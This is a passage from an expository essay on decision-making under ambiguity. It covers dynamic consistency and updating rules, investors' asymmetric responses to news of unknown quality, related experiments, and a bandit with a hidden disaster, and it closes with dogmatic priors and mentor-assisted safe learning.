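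Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, proved a theorem that seems to rule out any such remedy. As Hanany and Klibanoff explain it, the theorem has two main conditions:

- After an event, the agent ranks actions as it would have ranked them beforehand, holding fixed what it would have received if the event hadn't happened.
- Its preferences satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms both before and after the event, except for the sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two acts shouldn't depend on outcomes that they share.

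An agent that meets both conditions must choose as if it had a single probability for every event, so it can't make Ellsberg's pair of choices.

The off-branch update satisfies the first condition by construction, so it must violate the second. Under one of Savage's remaining axioms, the event someone would rather bet on shouldn't depend on the size of the prizes. The agent with the urn breaks this rule after the news. Suppose that yellow would have paid 1. The agent bets on black if a win pays 1 and a loss pays 0. If both prizes rise by 2, a win pays 3 and a loss pays 2. The worst case for either bet is then the urn with no black balls, where black scores 4/3 and red scores 5/3, so the agent now prefers red.

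So this agent has a view about which bet best protects its overall guarantee, but no settled view about which colour is more likely. Which bet is best depends on the prizes. Epstein and Le Breton's theorem is therefore a good reason not to call the agent's updated state a belief in the ordinary sense, though it doesn't make the agent's plan any worse.

The other two remedies avoid the theorem by requiring less consistency. Epstein and Schneider require it only for the sequence of announcements that the agent expects, and Hanany and Klibanoff require it only for the plan the agent chose. Hanany and Klibanoff also prove that they couldn't require much more. An updating rule can't preserve the agent's ranking of all the plans it could have chosen if the rule always gives the agent a new set of probabilities to use with the worst-case rule. The off-branch update preserves that ranking because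 it gives the agent something other than a set of probabilities.

An agent can also be consistent by refusing to rank many of its options. In a model by the economist Truman Bewley, an agent prefers one option to another only if it is better under every prior. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) describes the equivalence of dynamic consistency and prior-by-prior updating in this model as a kind of folk theorem. But with the urn, black is better under some priors and red under others, both before and after the news, so the agent's preferences are consistent but don't determine which to choose.

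### Is it a sunk cost?

In 2009, the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued that these difficulties discredit the whole approach. One of their complaints is that it makes agents sensitive to sunk costs. Suppose two people hear that the ball isn't yellow, and one of them holds a ticket that would have paid 1 on yellow. The ticket is now worthless, but an agent that keeps track of off-branch value will still bet on black if it holds the ticket and on red if it doesn't.

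Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object to agents that would pay to avoid information. They think Ellsberg's choices are mistakes rather than a rational response to ambiguity. In everyday life, people are right to distrust a bet if someone else may have fixed the odds, but they misapply this habit to an urn in a laboratory.

Epstein and Schneider make a similar objection to a robust control model by the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent. They compare two situations that differ only in what prices would have been if some other event had happened. The consumer has the same wealth and faces the same prices from now on in both. In the robust control model, the consumer may save different amounts in the two situations, and it is hard to see why.

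Marciano Siniscalchi replied to Al-Najjar and Weinstein that such behaviour reflects a trade-off. An agent can keep consequentialism, accept that it will sometimes want to change its plans, and take this into account from the start. Economists distinguish three ways of dealing with such a conflict, and on the urn they lead to different results:

- A resolute agent plans black and bets on black, so it guarantees 2/3.
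- A naive agent plans black, expecting a guarantee of 2/3, and then bets on red, which guarantees only 1/3.
- A sophisticated agent foresees that it will bet on red. It would pay up to 1/3 to commit itself to black, or to avoid hearing the news before it bets.

Siniscalchi's agent is sophisticated and refuses information deliberately, as a form of commitment. This answers the charge of irrationality fairly well, but the agent still has to give up information to get a commitment that a resolute agent can make without giving up any.

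A resolute agent needs a reason to care about a ticket that is now worthless. Hanany and Klibanoff appeal to the economist Mark Machina's argument that if someone's preferences never treated outcomes separately, it makes little sense to drop the ruled-out outcomes halfway through and evaluate the rest on their own.

This is more persuasive if the agent will face the same problem many times. Suppose someone fills 90 urns however they like, except that each must contain 30 red balls, and the agent draws once from each. If it bets on black whenever the ball isn't yellow, it wins 60 times on average. If it bets on red, it may win only 30 times on average. The agent misses the yellow prize in some rounds but collects it in others, so counting those prizes isn't a fallacy. If there is only one draw and the agent never committed to a plan, the case for betting on black is much weaker.

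Kosoy's defence of the off-branch update is also conditional. A critic might ask why the agent should care what it thought before the news, and Kosoy answers that a Bayesian faces the same question. Priors are subjective, so nothing forces today's beliefs to follow from yesterday's by Bayes' rule. But if an agent can decide how its later selves or a program it builds will act, it will want them to follow the plan that is best by its current standards. The same goes for learning algorithms, because researchers state the algorithms' guarantees relative to the prior.

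Kosoy also accepts that an agent may have good reason to trust its later reasoning over its earlier reasoning, for example if it has since done calculations it couldn't do before. In that case, it shouldn't bind itself to the old plan. But in the urn case, the agent considered "not yellow" in advance and worked out exactly what to do, so hearing it gives the agent no reason to think the plan was badly made.

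### What people do, and a rule without caution

In 2012, Adam Dominiak, Peter Duersch and Jean-Philippe Lefort ran an experiment with a dynamic version of this urn. Their subjects acted in line with consequentialism more often than with dynamic consistency. This suggests that many people, like the prior-by-prior agent, consider only what can still happen, though it doesn't show whether they should.

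Caution about ambiguity can't explain all the inconsistency. Suleymanov (2025), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, cites a 2021 experiment by Han Bleichrodt and colleagues in which about one in five subjects who were neutral towards ambiguity still violated dynamic consistency. Suleymanov's model is meant to describe such people. The agent has a best guess, called the benchmark prior, and a set of other priors that it can't rule out. It chooses by expected reward under the benchmark alone, so it never applies the worst-case rule. When news arrives, it does three things:

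1. It finds the priors in its set that gave the news the highest probability.
2. If there are several, it picks the one whose updated version is closest to the updated benchmark.
3. It applies Bayes' rule to that prior and uses the result to choose.

For this urn, the benchmark might give each colour a probability of 1/3. After hearing "not yellow", the agent moves to the prior in which all 60 balls are black. It then gives black a probability of 2/3 and red a probability of 1/3, whereas a Bayesian with the same benchmark would give each colour 1/2.

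Extra information about the urn makes the shift smaller. In another of Suleymanov's examples, with the colours again changed to match, the agent knows there are at least 20 black and 10 yellow balls. Its best guess is 40 black and 20 yellow. After "not yellow", a Bayesian would put the probability of black at 4/7 (about 0.57). Suleymanov's agent moves to the prior with 50 black balls and puts it at 5/8 (about 0.63).

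This agent can also abandon its plans. Suppose it starts with even odds on the three colours, and a winning bet on red pays 1.5 while one on black still pays 1. Before the news, betting on red adds 0.5 to the value of a plan and betting on black adds 0.33, so the agent plans to bet on red. After the news, red is worth 0.5 and black is worth 0.67, so it bets on black. What yellow would have paid makes no difference, because the agent isn't trying to hedge.

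Suleymanov defends the shift by pointing out that "not yellow" suggests the urn has more black balls than yellow ones. A Bayesian would agree. If every number of black balls from 0 to 60 is equally likely at first, the expected number rises from 30 to about 35 after the news. But the Bayesian still thinks the drawn ball is equally likely to be red or black, because every possible urn contains 30 red balls and the expected number of black balls before the news was also 30. The higher estimate would favour black only on a second draw from the same urn, with the first ball back in it.

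## An investor and news of unknown quality

Investors often receive news without knowing how reliable it is. A newspaper might report that a company's new product is selling well, and the investor is sure this has some bearing on the company's profits but can't tell how much. A robust agent in this position still takes good news into account, but gives it less weight than equally strong bad news.

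### Why bad news counts for more

This result comes from Epstein and Schneider (2008), in *Ambiguity, Information Quality, and Asset Pricing*. In Epstein and Schneider's 2004 draft of the same paper, the true value v of an asset has a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². The news is a signal s, which equals v plus some noise. The noise averages zero, but the agent knows only that its variance σ² lies in a certain range. For any particular σ², Bayes' rule gives:

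$$\mathbb{E}[v\mid s]=m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(s-m)$$

The fraction is the weight the agent puts on the news, which is close to 1 for a precise signal and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

An agent that owns the asset calculates this mean for every σ² in the range and uses the lowest. If the news is good, the lowest mean comes from putting the smallest weight on the signal, so the agent treats the signal as noisy. If the news is bad, it comes from the largest weight, so the agent treats the signal as precise.

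Suppose that m is 0, τ² is 1 and the noise variance is between 0.25 and 4. The weight is then between 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. News of +1 raises the worst-case mean by 0.2, and news of −1 lowers it by 0.8. The Bayesian in this table gives even odds to noise variances of 0.25 and 4:

| News | Robust owner's estimate | Bayesian's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| −1 | −0.80 | −0.56 |
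| +4 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| −4 | −3.20 | −0.84 |

The Bayesian treats good and bad news alike, and is sceptical of extreme news because a precise signal would rarely be so far from the prior mean. The robust owner is sceptical only of good news. After a signal of −4, the owner's estimate is close to −4, although a noisy signal is about 60 times as likely as a precise one to produce that figure. With a likelihood threshold of 0.1, the owner would rule out the highest levels of precision and estimate about −2.2.

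The owner has no fixed opinion about the quality of the news. A short seller, who gains if the asset turns out to be worth less, would treat the same good news as precise and the same bad news as noisy. Epstein and Schneider show this with two urns. Each again contains a coin ball, which is black or white with even odds, and the agent bets on its colour after seeing one draw from the urn. One urn also holds two black and two white balls, so a black draw raises the chance of a black coin ball to 3/5. The other holds either one extra ball of each colour or three of each, so a black draw raises the chance to either 2/3 or 4/7.

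A robust agent values a bet on black at 3/5 with the first urn and 4/7 with the second, and a bet on white at 2/5 with the first and 1/3 with the second. It therefore prefers the first urn for either bet, although it would have been indifferent between the urns before the draw. A Bayesian who thinks the number of extra balls has nothing to do with the coin can't have both preferences. They would prefer the first urn for black only if they thought the probability of there being just one extra ball of each colour was below 3/10, and for white only if they thought it was above 3/10.

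Repeated good news eventually persuades the robust owner. If every report is +1, its estimate reaches 0.5 after four reports and 0.9 after 36. The owner can learn from good news because every report is about the same fixed value, whereas the slot-machine agent learned nothing from a good run because past rewards had no bearing on future ones. If there were no upper limit on the noise variance, the owner would ignore good news.

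Mixed news is a bigger problem. If each report can have its own noise level, one report of +1 and one of −1 leave the owner's estimate at −0.71. As more reports arrive, half of each kind, the estimate falls towards −0.88. The estimate of a Bayesian who thought all the reports were equally reliable would stay at 0.

### A discount before the news arrives

Epstein and Schneider's investor also wants a discount for holding an asset that will be the subject of unclear news. In the numerical example, the investor's valuation will rise by 0.2 for each unit of good news and fall by 0.8 for each unit of bad news. Before the news arrives, the worst case is that the noise variance is 4, because more extreme signals do more damage. The asset is then worth:

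$$-(0.8-0.2)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+4}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx-0.54$$

It would be worth 0 if no news were coming. The agent treats the signal as noisy when working out how bad the news might be, but as precise when interpreting bad news. No single noise level fits both. As with the enlarged set for the partly disclosed urn, the agent reasons backwards from its later beliefs and reaches a lower value than any of its original models would give.

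For a Bayesian in Epstein and Schneider's model, the quality of future news doesn't affect today's price. They suggest that a share price might fall after a merger announcement, even if the merger is a good idea, because investors expect a period of confusing news.

The main application is to the US stock market after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. When the market reopened on 17 September, prices fell for a week and then gradually recovered. This is hard to explain if investors know how accurate the news is. If it is accurate, such a long run of bad reports is very unlikely when nothing fundamental has changed, and if it is inaccurate, investors should barely react. Investors who don't know how accurate the news is take every bad report seriously, so a less extreme run of reports would be enough to explain the fall.

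### Fearing that bad times will last

Hansen and Sargent (2010) reach a similar result in a different way in *Fragile beliefs and the price of uncertainty*. They describe a pessimist as someone who "thinks that good news is temporary and that bad news endures", and show how a consumer who distrusts their own models can come to behave like one.

The consumer starts with a single probability distribution P, but an imaginary opponent may replace it with another distribution Q. The opponent wants to lower the consumer's expected utility u, and pays a penalty for moving away from P:

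$$\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[u]+\theta\,\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\ln\frac{Q}{P}\Big]\Big\}\quad\Rightarrow\quad Q\;\propto\;P\,e^{-u/\theta}$$

The second expectation is the relative entropy of Q with respect to P, which measures how easily one could use data to distinguish the two. The solution shifts probability towards the outcomes that would leave the consumer worst off. If θ is very large, the consumer trusts P, and if θ is close to 0, only the worst outcome matters.

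Suppose the Bayesian with even odds on the two noise levels faces the opponent, who can change only those odds. Suppose also that utility equals the estimated value and θ is 1. News of +1 then gives an estimate of 0.47 instead of 0.56, and news of −1 gives −0.64 instead of −0.56. This asymmetry is milder than the robust owner's, whose estimates of 0.2 and −0.8 are the limits as θ approaches 0.

The asymmetry appears only if the consumer is unsure of the noise level. If the consumer knows that the noise variance is 1, the ordinary estimates are 0.5 and −0.5, and an opponent who can change beliefs about the asset's value lowers both by the same amount.

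In Hansen and Sargent's application, a consumer is uncertain how long changes in economic growth last. The consumer considers two models of US consumption. In one, about half of any unusual growth carries over to the next quarter, and in the other, 99% does. The models fit the data from 1948 to 2009 equally well, so a consumer who initially considers them equally likely still does after seeing the data.

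The persistent model makes the future riskier, so the fearful consumer always gives it extra weight, but how much depends on recent growth. After several bad quarters, the persistent model predicts years of slow growth, and the consumer shifts a lot of probability towards it. After several good quarters, it predicts years of fast growth, which makes it less frightening, so the shift is smaller. Hansen and Sargent (2020), in *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous*, find the same pattern in a later model, where the investor especially fears that low growth will persist and that high growth won't.

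In the 2010 model, the consumer sometimes fears good news. Unexpectedly high growth can be evidence for the persistent model, and the consumer may dislike that evidence more than they like the extra consumption. This fear became much rarer when Hansen and Sargent removed the consumer's doubts about how each model's state changes over time and increased the other doubts to compensate.

### How a penalty differs from a fixed set

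An agent with a fixed set of models guards fully against every model in the set and ignores all others. With a penalty, the agent considers any distribution that gives zero probability to events that have zero probability under P, and the penalty grows with the distribution's distance from P. Relative entropy can also define a fixed set, made up of every distribution within a certain distance of P.

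The size of a bet affects caution under the penalty approach, but not when the agent uses a fixed set of probabilities. Take a bet with an even chance of winning under P. An agent whose set of winning probabilities runs from 0.4 to 0.6 uses 0.4 whether the prize is large or small. Under the penalty approach with θ = 1, the probability used is 0.475 for a prize of 0.1 units of utility, 0.27 for a prize of 1 and almost 0 for a prize of 10.

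Epstein and Schneider (2010), in *Ambiguity and Asset Markets*, explain why this matters to investors. An investor who uses a penalty is almost neutral towards very small risks, so they will buy at least a little of any asset that looks profitable under P. An investor with a fixed set may stay out of the market, even after moderately good news.

The choice of θ is hard to justify from the consumer's preferences alone, so Hansen and Sargent base it on statistics. They choose penalties for which a test on the available data would confuse P with the worst-case distribution 20% of the time. The consumer then worries mainly about models that the data can't easily rule out.

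### How eighty years of returns change an investor's confidence

Epstein and Schneider apply their learning model to an investor who uses past stock returns to estimate the equity premium, the amount by which stocks are expected to outperform a safe asset. The investor knows that annual volatility σ is 19% and that the safe asset pays 2% a year after inflation. A likelihood threshold of 0.15 leaves a range of possible premiums around the estimate, and the range narrows as data accumulate. If even the lowest premium in the range is positive, an investor with logarithmic utility and a short horizon holds this share of their wealth in stocks after t years:

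$$\frac{\text{estimated premium}-1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{t}}{\sigma^2}$$

A Bayesian in the same model leaves out the second term in the numerator. Using US returns from 1926 onwards, Epstein and Schneider report that the robust investor's share rose from 5.8% in December 1976 to 59.3% in December 2004. The other figures in this table follow from those shares and the formula:

| | December 1976 | December 2004 |
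|---|---|---|
| Years of returns | 51 | 79 |
| Estimated premium | 5.4% | 6.3% |
| Lowest premium in the range | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Bayesian's share in stocks | 150% | 175% |
| Robust investor's share in stocks | 5.8% | 59.3% |

A share above 100% means borrowing to buy stocks. The robust investor's share rose by about 54 percentage points, of which about 25 came from the higher estimate and 28 from the narrower range. The Bayesian has no reason to buy more just because the estimate is better supported. Epstein and Schneider find that the Bayesian's share had no upward trend and was higher in the 1960s than at the peak of the 1990s boom.

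Once invested, the robust investor responds to a change in the estimate exactly as the Bayesian does, whether the change is up or down. The investor knows how noisy returns are, so they give bad returns no extra weight. A slightly below-average year can even lead them to buy more, because another year of data narrows the range. After 51 years of data, they raise the share they invest unless the next year's return is more than about 2.6 percentage points below average.

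Good returns have no effect on the short-horizon investor while the range includes zero. How long that lasts depends on what the investor thinks can be learned from returns. In one version, part of the premium may keep changing unpredictably, by up to 1.2 percentage points a year in either direction, and no amount of data reduces this uncertainty. This lowers the share by about 33 percentage points, which leaves about 26% in 2004 and nothing in 1976.

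An investor with a longer horizon may buy stocks after very poor returns. In one example, five years of data suggest a premium of −15%, and an investor planning for ten years puts almost 30% of their wealth in stocks. They can profit later if the premium is clearly positive or, by selling short, if it is clearly negative. They fear an estimate close to zero, which would leave them no profitable trade. High returns would move the estimate from −15% towards zero, but would also raise the value of the investor's stocks, so holding stocks insures against that outcome.

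A Bayesian could match the robust investor's holdings in both 1976 and 2004, but only with a strange prior. In 1926, they would have had to expect a premium of −6.41% a year with a standard deviation of just 0.88%. With that prior, they would have sold stocks short in every year before 1963, whereas the robust investor already held more than 20% in stocks in the early 1960s. The calculation shows that growing confidence could greatly affect investment, but doesn't test whether real investors behave this way.

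### What people do with unclear signals

In *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, Epstein and Halevy (2023) ran a laboratory experiment in Toronto on how people respond to unclear news. Subjects could win 20 dollars by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of ten. A fair coin toss determined whether the urn held nine red balls and one black or the reverse. After choosing a colour, each subject stated what known chance of winning 20 dollars they would find as attractive as the bet.

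The experimenters then described a second urn, which held the same ten balls plus equal numbers of extra red and black ones. One group knew that there were five extra balls of each colour, while the other knew only that there were either none or 45 of each. Without seeing a draw, subjects valued their original bet twice more, once supposing that a ball drawn from the second urn was red and once supposing that it was black.

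For the group with five extra balls of each colour, Bayes' rule gives a chance of winning of 0.66 after a ball of the chosen colour and 0.34 after the other colour. For the other group, a favourable ball raises the chance to 0.82 if there are no extra balls but only to 0.53 if there are 45 of each. An unfavourable ball lowers it to 0.18 or 0.47 respectively. Epstein and Schneider's model predicts that a robust subject will use the lower value in each case, 0.53 and 0.18, which average 0.36. A Bayesian's two values should average 0.5, the chance of winning without information from the second urn.

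Epstein and Halevy recruited 154 people and analysed 129, excluding those who gave inconsistent answers or valued the bet less after a favourable ball than after an unfavourable one. They compared the average of each subject's two later values with that subject's starting value:

| Average of the two later values | Known accuracy (60 people) | Unknown accuracy (69 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.025 of the starting value | 50% | 32% |
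| Lower, as the model predicts | 20% | 32% |
| Higher | 30% | 36% |

The fall from 50% to 32% is statistically significant, so unclear signals change how people update. The evidence for caution is weaker. The share with a lower average rose from 12 people in 60 to 22 in 69, which gives a p-value of about 0.13 on a standard two-sided test. Even in the second group, more people had a higher average than a lower one.

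The responses to each kind of signal are stronger evidence against the model. After a favourable ball of unknown accuracy, about three-quarters of subjects gave values below the Bayesian benchmark of 0.68, as the model predicts. But after an unfavourable ball, 64 of the 69 gave values above the benchmark of 0.32, whereas the model predicts 0.18. Most subjects underreacted to both good and bad news. Epstein and Halevy point out that this would make sense if subjects thought the less informative urn was more likely.

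Two other experiments also gave mixed results. Yucheng Liang (2022) found that people react less to a source whose accuracy may be high or low than to one of medium accuracy, especially when the news is good. This fits the predicted asymmetry better, although people still underreacted to bad news. Denis Shishkin and Pietro Ortoleva (2023) tested for dilation by sending subjects messages that might be true or false, depending on a draw from an ambiguous urn. The standard models predict that people who dislike ambiguity will value their bets less after any such message, but these subjects didn't lower their valuations.

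### Caution or bias?

Epstein and Schneider argue that it would be irrational for someone with poor information to act as if they were much better informed. They also reject the charge of paranoia, because the set need not include every logically possible model. On this view, an owner who values an asset at 0.2 after good news is using the lowest mean that their information allows, not predicting what the asset will be worth. This is a sensible basis for a decision if overvaluing the asset would be disastrous.

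The same figures are biased as estimates. If the noise variance is actually 1, the owner's valuation after the news averages −0.34, while the asset is worth 0 on average. Anyone who regularly bought from the owner at those valuations would make a profit.

The strong reaction to bad news is hard to justify, even by the worst-case rule, if the owner can commit to a plan before hearing the news. Suppose the owner can sell the asset for −0.3 after hearing it. An owner who updates first will sell if the news is below −0.375, because 0.8 × −0.375 = −0.3. This plan guarantees an average gain of about 0.046 over always keeping the asset. Selling only if the news is below −1.5 guarantees about 0.067, which is the best possible guarantee. The second plan gives bad news a weight of 0.2, the same weight the owner gives good news.

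This calculation assumes that the noise level doesn't depend on whether the news is good or bad. That may be wrong for company news, since managers have more reason to exaggerate good results than to invent bad ones. If good reports are noisier than bad ones, an investor should trust them less, as would a Bayesian who knew about the exaggeration. In Epstein and Halevy's experiment, though, the number of extra balls didn't depend on the colour drawn, so there was no such reason to treat favourable signals as less reliable.

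## A slot machine that may hide a disaster

An investor hears news about an asset whether or not they own it, but an agent at a slot machine sees only the results of the arm it pulls. If it avoids an arm for fear of a disaster, it never finds out whether the fear was justified. Aryal and colleagues created this situation in another experiment, which they present as a case where their robust agent does learn.

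One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, every pull of the better arm also has a small chance of costing the agent 1,000. These probabilities stay the same throughout a run.

The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. The robust agent considers both "safe" and "risky" possible but assigns neither a probability, though like the Bayesians it starts with even odds on which arm is better. Some of the Bayesians are greedy, meaning they always pull the arm with the highest expected reward. Others use Thompson sampling, drawing one possible world at random from their current beliefs and pulling the best arm for that world.

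Regret is measured against the best arm in the true environment. Each pull is scored by its expected reward, so an agent gets no credit for avoiding a disaster by luck.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Agent's starting probability of risk | Runs with a disaster | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Robust | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
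| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Robust | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

If most worlds are risky, the robust agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian who knows this, and far better than one who thinks the risk is 1%. If most worlds are safe, it loses about 40 while the greedy Bayesian loses less than 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that this loss comes from not assigning the risk a probability.

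### How much risk makes a Bayesian cautious

The paper doesn't state the chance of a disaster or the number of rounds, but both can be worked out from the regrets. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 40 means 100 rounds. In a risky world, 100 pulls of the better arm add 960, or 9.6 each. The worse arm averages 0.3, so the better arm must average −9.3. It would average 0.7 without disasters, so they lower its average by 10. Each disaster subtracts 1,000, so the chance of one is 1% per pull. At that rate, 63% of agents that pulled the better arm 100 times would have a disaster, close to the 65% in the table.

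Suppose a Bayesian has worked out which arm is better and gives risk a probability of α. The two arms are then equally good when:

$$0.7-10\,\alpha=0.3\quad\Rightarrow\quad\alpha=0.04$$

A greedy Bayesian avoids the better arm if it thinks the risk is above 4%. One that started with even odds on safe and risky would have behaved almost exactly like the robust agent. So the experiment shows that a prior of 1% is dangerous when 99% of worlds are risky, but it doesn't show that an agent does better without a prior.

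A Bayesian who plans ahead should be a little bolder, because they can leave the arm after the first disaster. Over 100 rounds, pulling the better arm until a disaster happens gains 40 in a safe world and loses about 609 in a risky one, so it is worthwhile if the probability that the world is risky is below about 6%. Over 10,000 rounds, the same plan gains 4,000 in a safe world and loses only about 960 in a risky one, so it is worthwhile even for a Bayesian who is 80% sure that the world is risky.

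An agent following the worst-case rule won't try the better arm, however long the game is, because trying it always lowers the guarantee. An agent that chose whichever of the two plans had the smaller worst-case regret would try the better arm in any game longer than about 2,400 rounds.

### An agent that leaves a winning arm

At first, the robust agent doesn't know which arm to avoid. An arm's worst-case value is its value in a risky world, 0.3 − 9.6q, where q is the probability that it is the better arm. Both arms start with q = 0.5 and so a value of −4.5, so the agent picks one at random.

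If that arm wins, the probability that it is the better one rises to 0.7. Its worst-case value falls to −6.4 while the other arm's rises to −2.6, so the agent switches. If the arm pays nothing, the agent becomes more confident that it is the worse one and keeps playing it. The infra-Bayesian update doesn't change this behaviour, because counting the disasters that could have happened only makes the risky world look worse.

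This explains the robust agent's figures. In the median run, it pulls the better arm once, for a loss of 9.6 in a risky world. In unlucky runs, the worse arm wins early and the agent mistakes it for the better one. The agent pulls the trapped arm 15 or more times in about 5% of runs, and 4% of runs include a disaster. In a safe world, the same behaviour usually leaves it on the worse arm for the other 99 rounds.

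So Aryal and colleagues are right that this agent learns, but it learns only which arm pays better, not whether there is a trap. It then avoids the better-paying arm, which is sensible if the world is risky, because a high payout rate then indicates the trap.

### Why winning is no evidence of safety

Suppose someone else keeps pulling the better arm while the agent watches. The possible results have these probabilities:

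| Result of a pull | Safe world | Risky world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| −1,000 | 0 | 0.01 |

A win is equally likely in both worlds, so even 100 wins in a row would leave a Bayesian's probability of risk unchanged. Each 0 multiplies the odds of risk by 29/30, so a run of 0s is better evidence of safety than a run of wins.

This odd result arises because the design has disasters replace some of the zeros. If they replaced some of the wins instead, each win would be weak evidence of safety and the zeros would be no evidence either way. Under either design, 100 pulls in a safe world would typically reduce the odds of risk to a little over a third of their starting value.

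A robust agent with a likelihood threshold of 0.1 would stop worrying about the risky world after z zeros and no disaster, where:

$$\left(\frac{0.29}{0.30}\right)^{z}<0.1\quad\Rightarrow\quad z\ge 68$$

Seeing 68 zeros in a safe world takes about 227 pulls, which is more than twice the length of the game. An agent could make these pulls itself, but in a risky world it would have about a 90% chance of hitting a disaster before the 68th zero.

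With the same threshold, only 14 trial plays were enough to reassure the agent with the fixed arm, because it was worried that the arm paid too rarely and every result was evidence about that. Here, the agent is worried about a rare event that has almost no effect on the ordinary results.

The 227 pulls are enough only because the agent knows that a risky arm has a disaster once in 100 pulls. If it didn't know the rate, it would need to show that the rate was below 1 in 2,500, the point at which the expected loss from disasters cancels the better arm's advantage of 0.4. By a standard rule of thumb, n pulls without a disaster give 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n, so the agent would need about 7,500 pulls without a disaster.

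### How avoidance keeps a fear alive

An agent that avoids the better arm never sees this evidence. The worse arm gives the same results in both worlds, so 99 rounds on it reveal nothing about the risk. The agent's caution looks as reasonable at the end of the game as it did at the start, even if there was never any danger.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call a similar pattern in people and organisations the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided even cold ones. Learners who repeat what has worked stop trying options that begin badly, so they rarely discover that some of these are good. Learning more slowly or less precisely reduces the effect, but it also makes people stay longer with options that really are bad. The robust agent's problem is more severe, because it can avoid the better arm without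 ever having had a disaster.

Ordinary ambiguity can have the same effect without any disaster. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which a player can take a sure payment of slightly more than 1 or try to match an opponent's choice of heads or tails. In the high-stakes version, a match pays 4 and a mismatch pays 0. A Bayesian always expects at least 2 from the better guess, so it never takes the sure payment. A player who follows the worst-case rule and can't randomise values either guess at 0, so it takes the sure payment. It then learns nothing about its opponents and has no reason to change its mind. If it could choose by tossing a coin, its expected payoff would be 2 whatever the opponent did.

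A single prior doesn't always prevent this. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, a theoretical Bayesian agent whose prior covers every computable environment. Their "dogmatic" prior gives a high probability to a world that seems normal while the agent follows a certain policy but gives zero reward forever if it deviates. As long as the agent follows the policy, the results it sees are as likely in this world as under the rest of the prior, so the world's probability never falls.

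One such prior gives the threatening world a probability of about 91%. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, deviating is then worth at most about 0.09, so the agent keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that in a bandit problem, a prior of this kind can keep the agent on any arm with a positive expected reward.

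The greedy Bayesian who starts above 4% on the trap machine is in a similar position. A Bayesian who plans ahead would test the better arm if the game were long enough, but only because a disaster there loses 1,000 and play continues. If a disaster ended the game, the Bayesian would also have more to lose in a longer game.

### Safer ways to get the evidence

Someone could let the agent play the better arm for a hundredth of the usual stakes, so that it would lose only 10 in a disaster. In a safe world, the agent would give up about 66 in rewards from the other arm while waiting for 68 zeros, and would recover that in about 166 rounds at full stakes. In a risky world, it would lose about 35 on average during the test. It would still mistake a risky arm for a safe one about 10% of the time, and then face disasters at full stakes. The test also assumes that the machine behaves the same way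 at low stakes, which may be false if an opponent is using the arm as a lure.

A player gives up even less by using other people's results, but the record must be complete. If players who suffer a disaster stop reporting, even a thousand disaster-free reports prove little. Even an accurate list of winnings is useless on this machine, because only the zeros are evidence of safety.

People often fail to use such evidence. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025), in *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, ran five experiments with learners who had come to avoid good options. Watching a partner who used the best rule helped a significant number of them, but most kept avoiding those options, mainly because they had trouble working out the rule from the partner's choices.

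Neither cheap tests nor other people's records would persuade an agent that applies the worst-case rule to its original set of possible worlds. As with the machines that reset every round, any finite record might be misleading in the bad world, so the agent needs some way to drop that world from its set.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Testing an option is much more dangerous when the harm is permanent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. An agent that tries both to find out may never recover. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) argues more generally that trial-and-error learning works only if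 catastrophe is impossible.

One solution is to let someone else take the unfamiliar actions. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that learns from a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent has a prior over many models of the world and updates it by Bayes' rule. In each round, it does the following:

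1. It ranks the models by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a share β of the total.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over the models it has kept.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
4. It lets the mentor act if the mentor's value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0, the lowest possible. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

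This agent uses the worst-case rule, but it needs a prior to decide which models count. Suppose its prior gives a 10% chance that the trap machine is risky, and β is 0.95. The safe model has only 90% of the probability, which is less than β, so the agent keeps both models and avoids the better arm. If the mentor pulls that arm and gets 23 zeros without a disaster, the probability that the machine is safe rises above 95%. The agent then drops the risky model and plays the better arm itself. In a safe world, the mentor takes about 77 pulls to reach this point.

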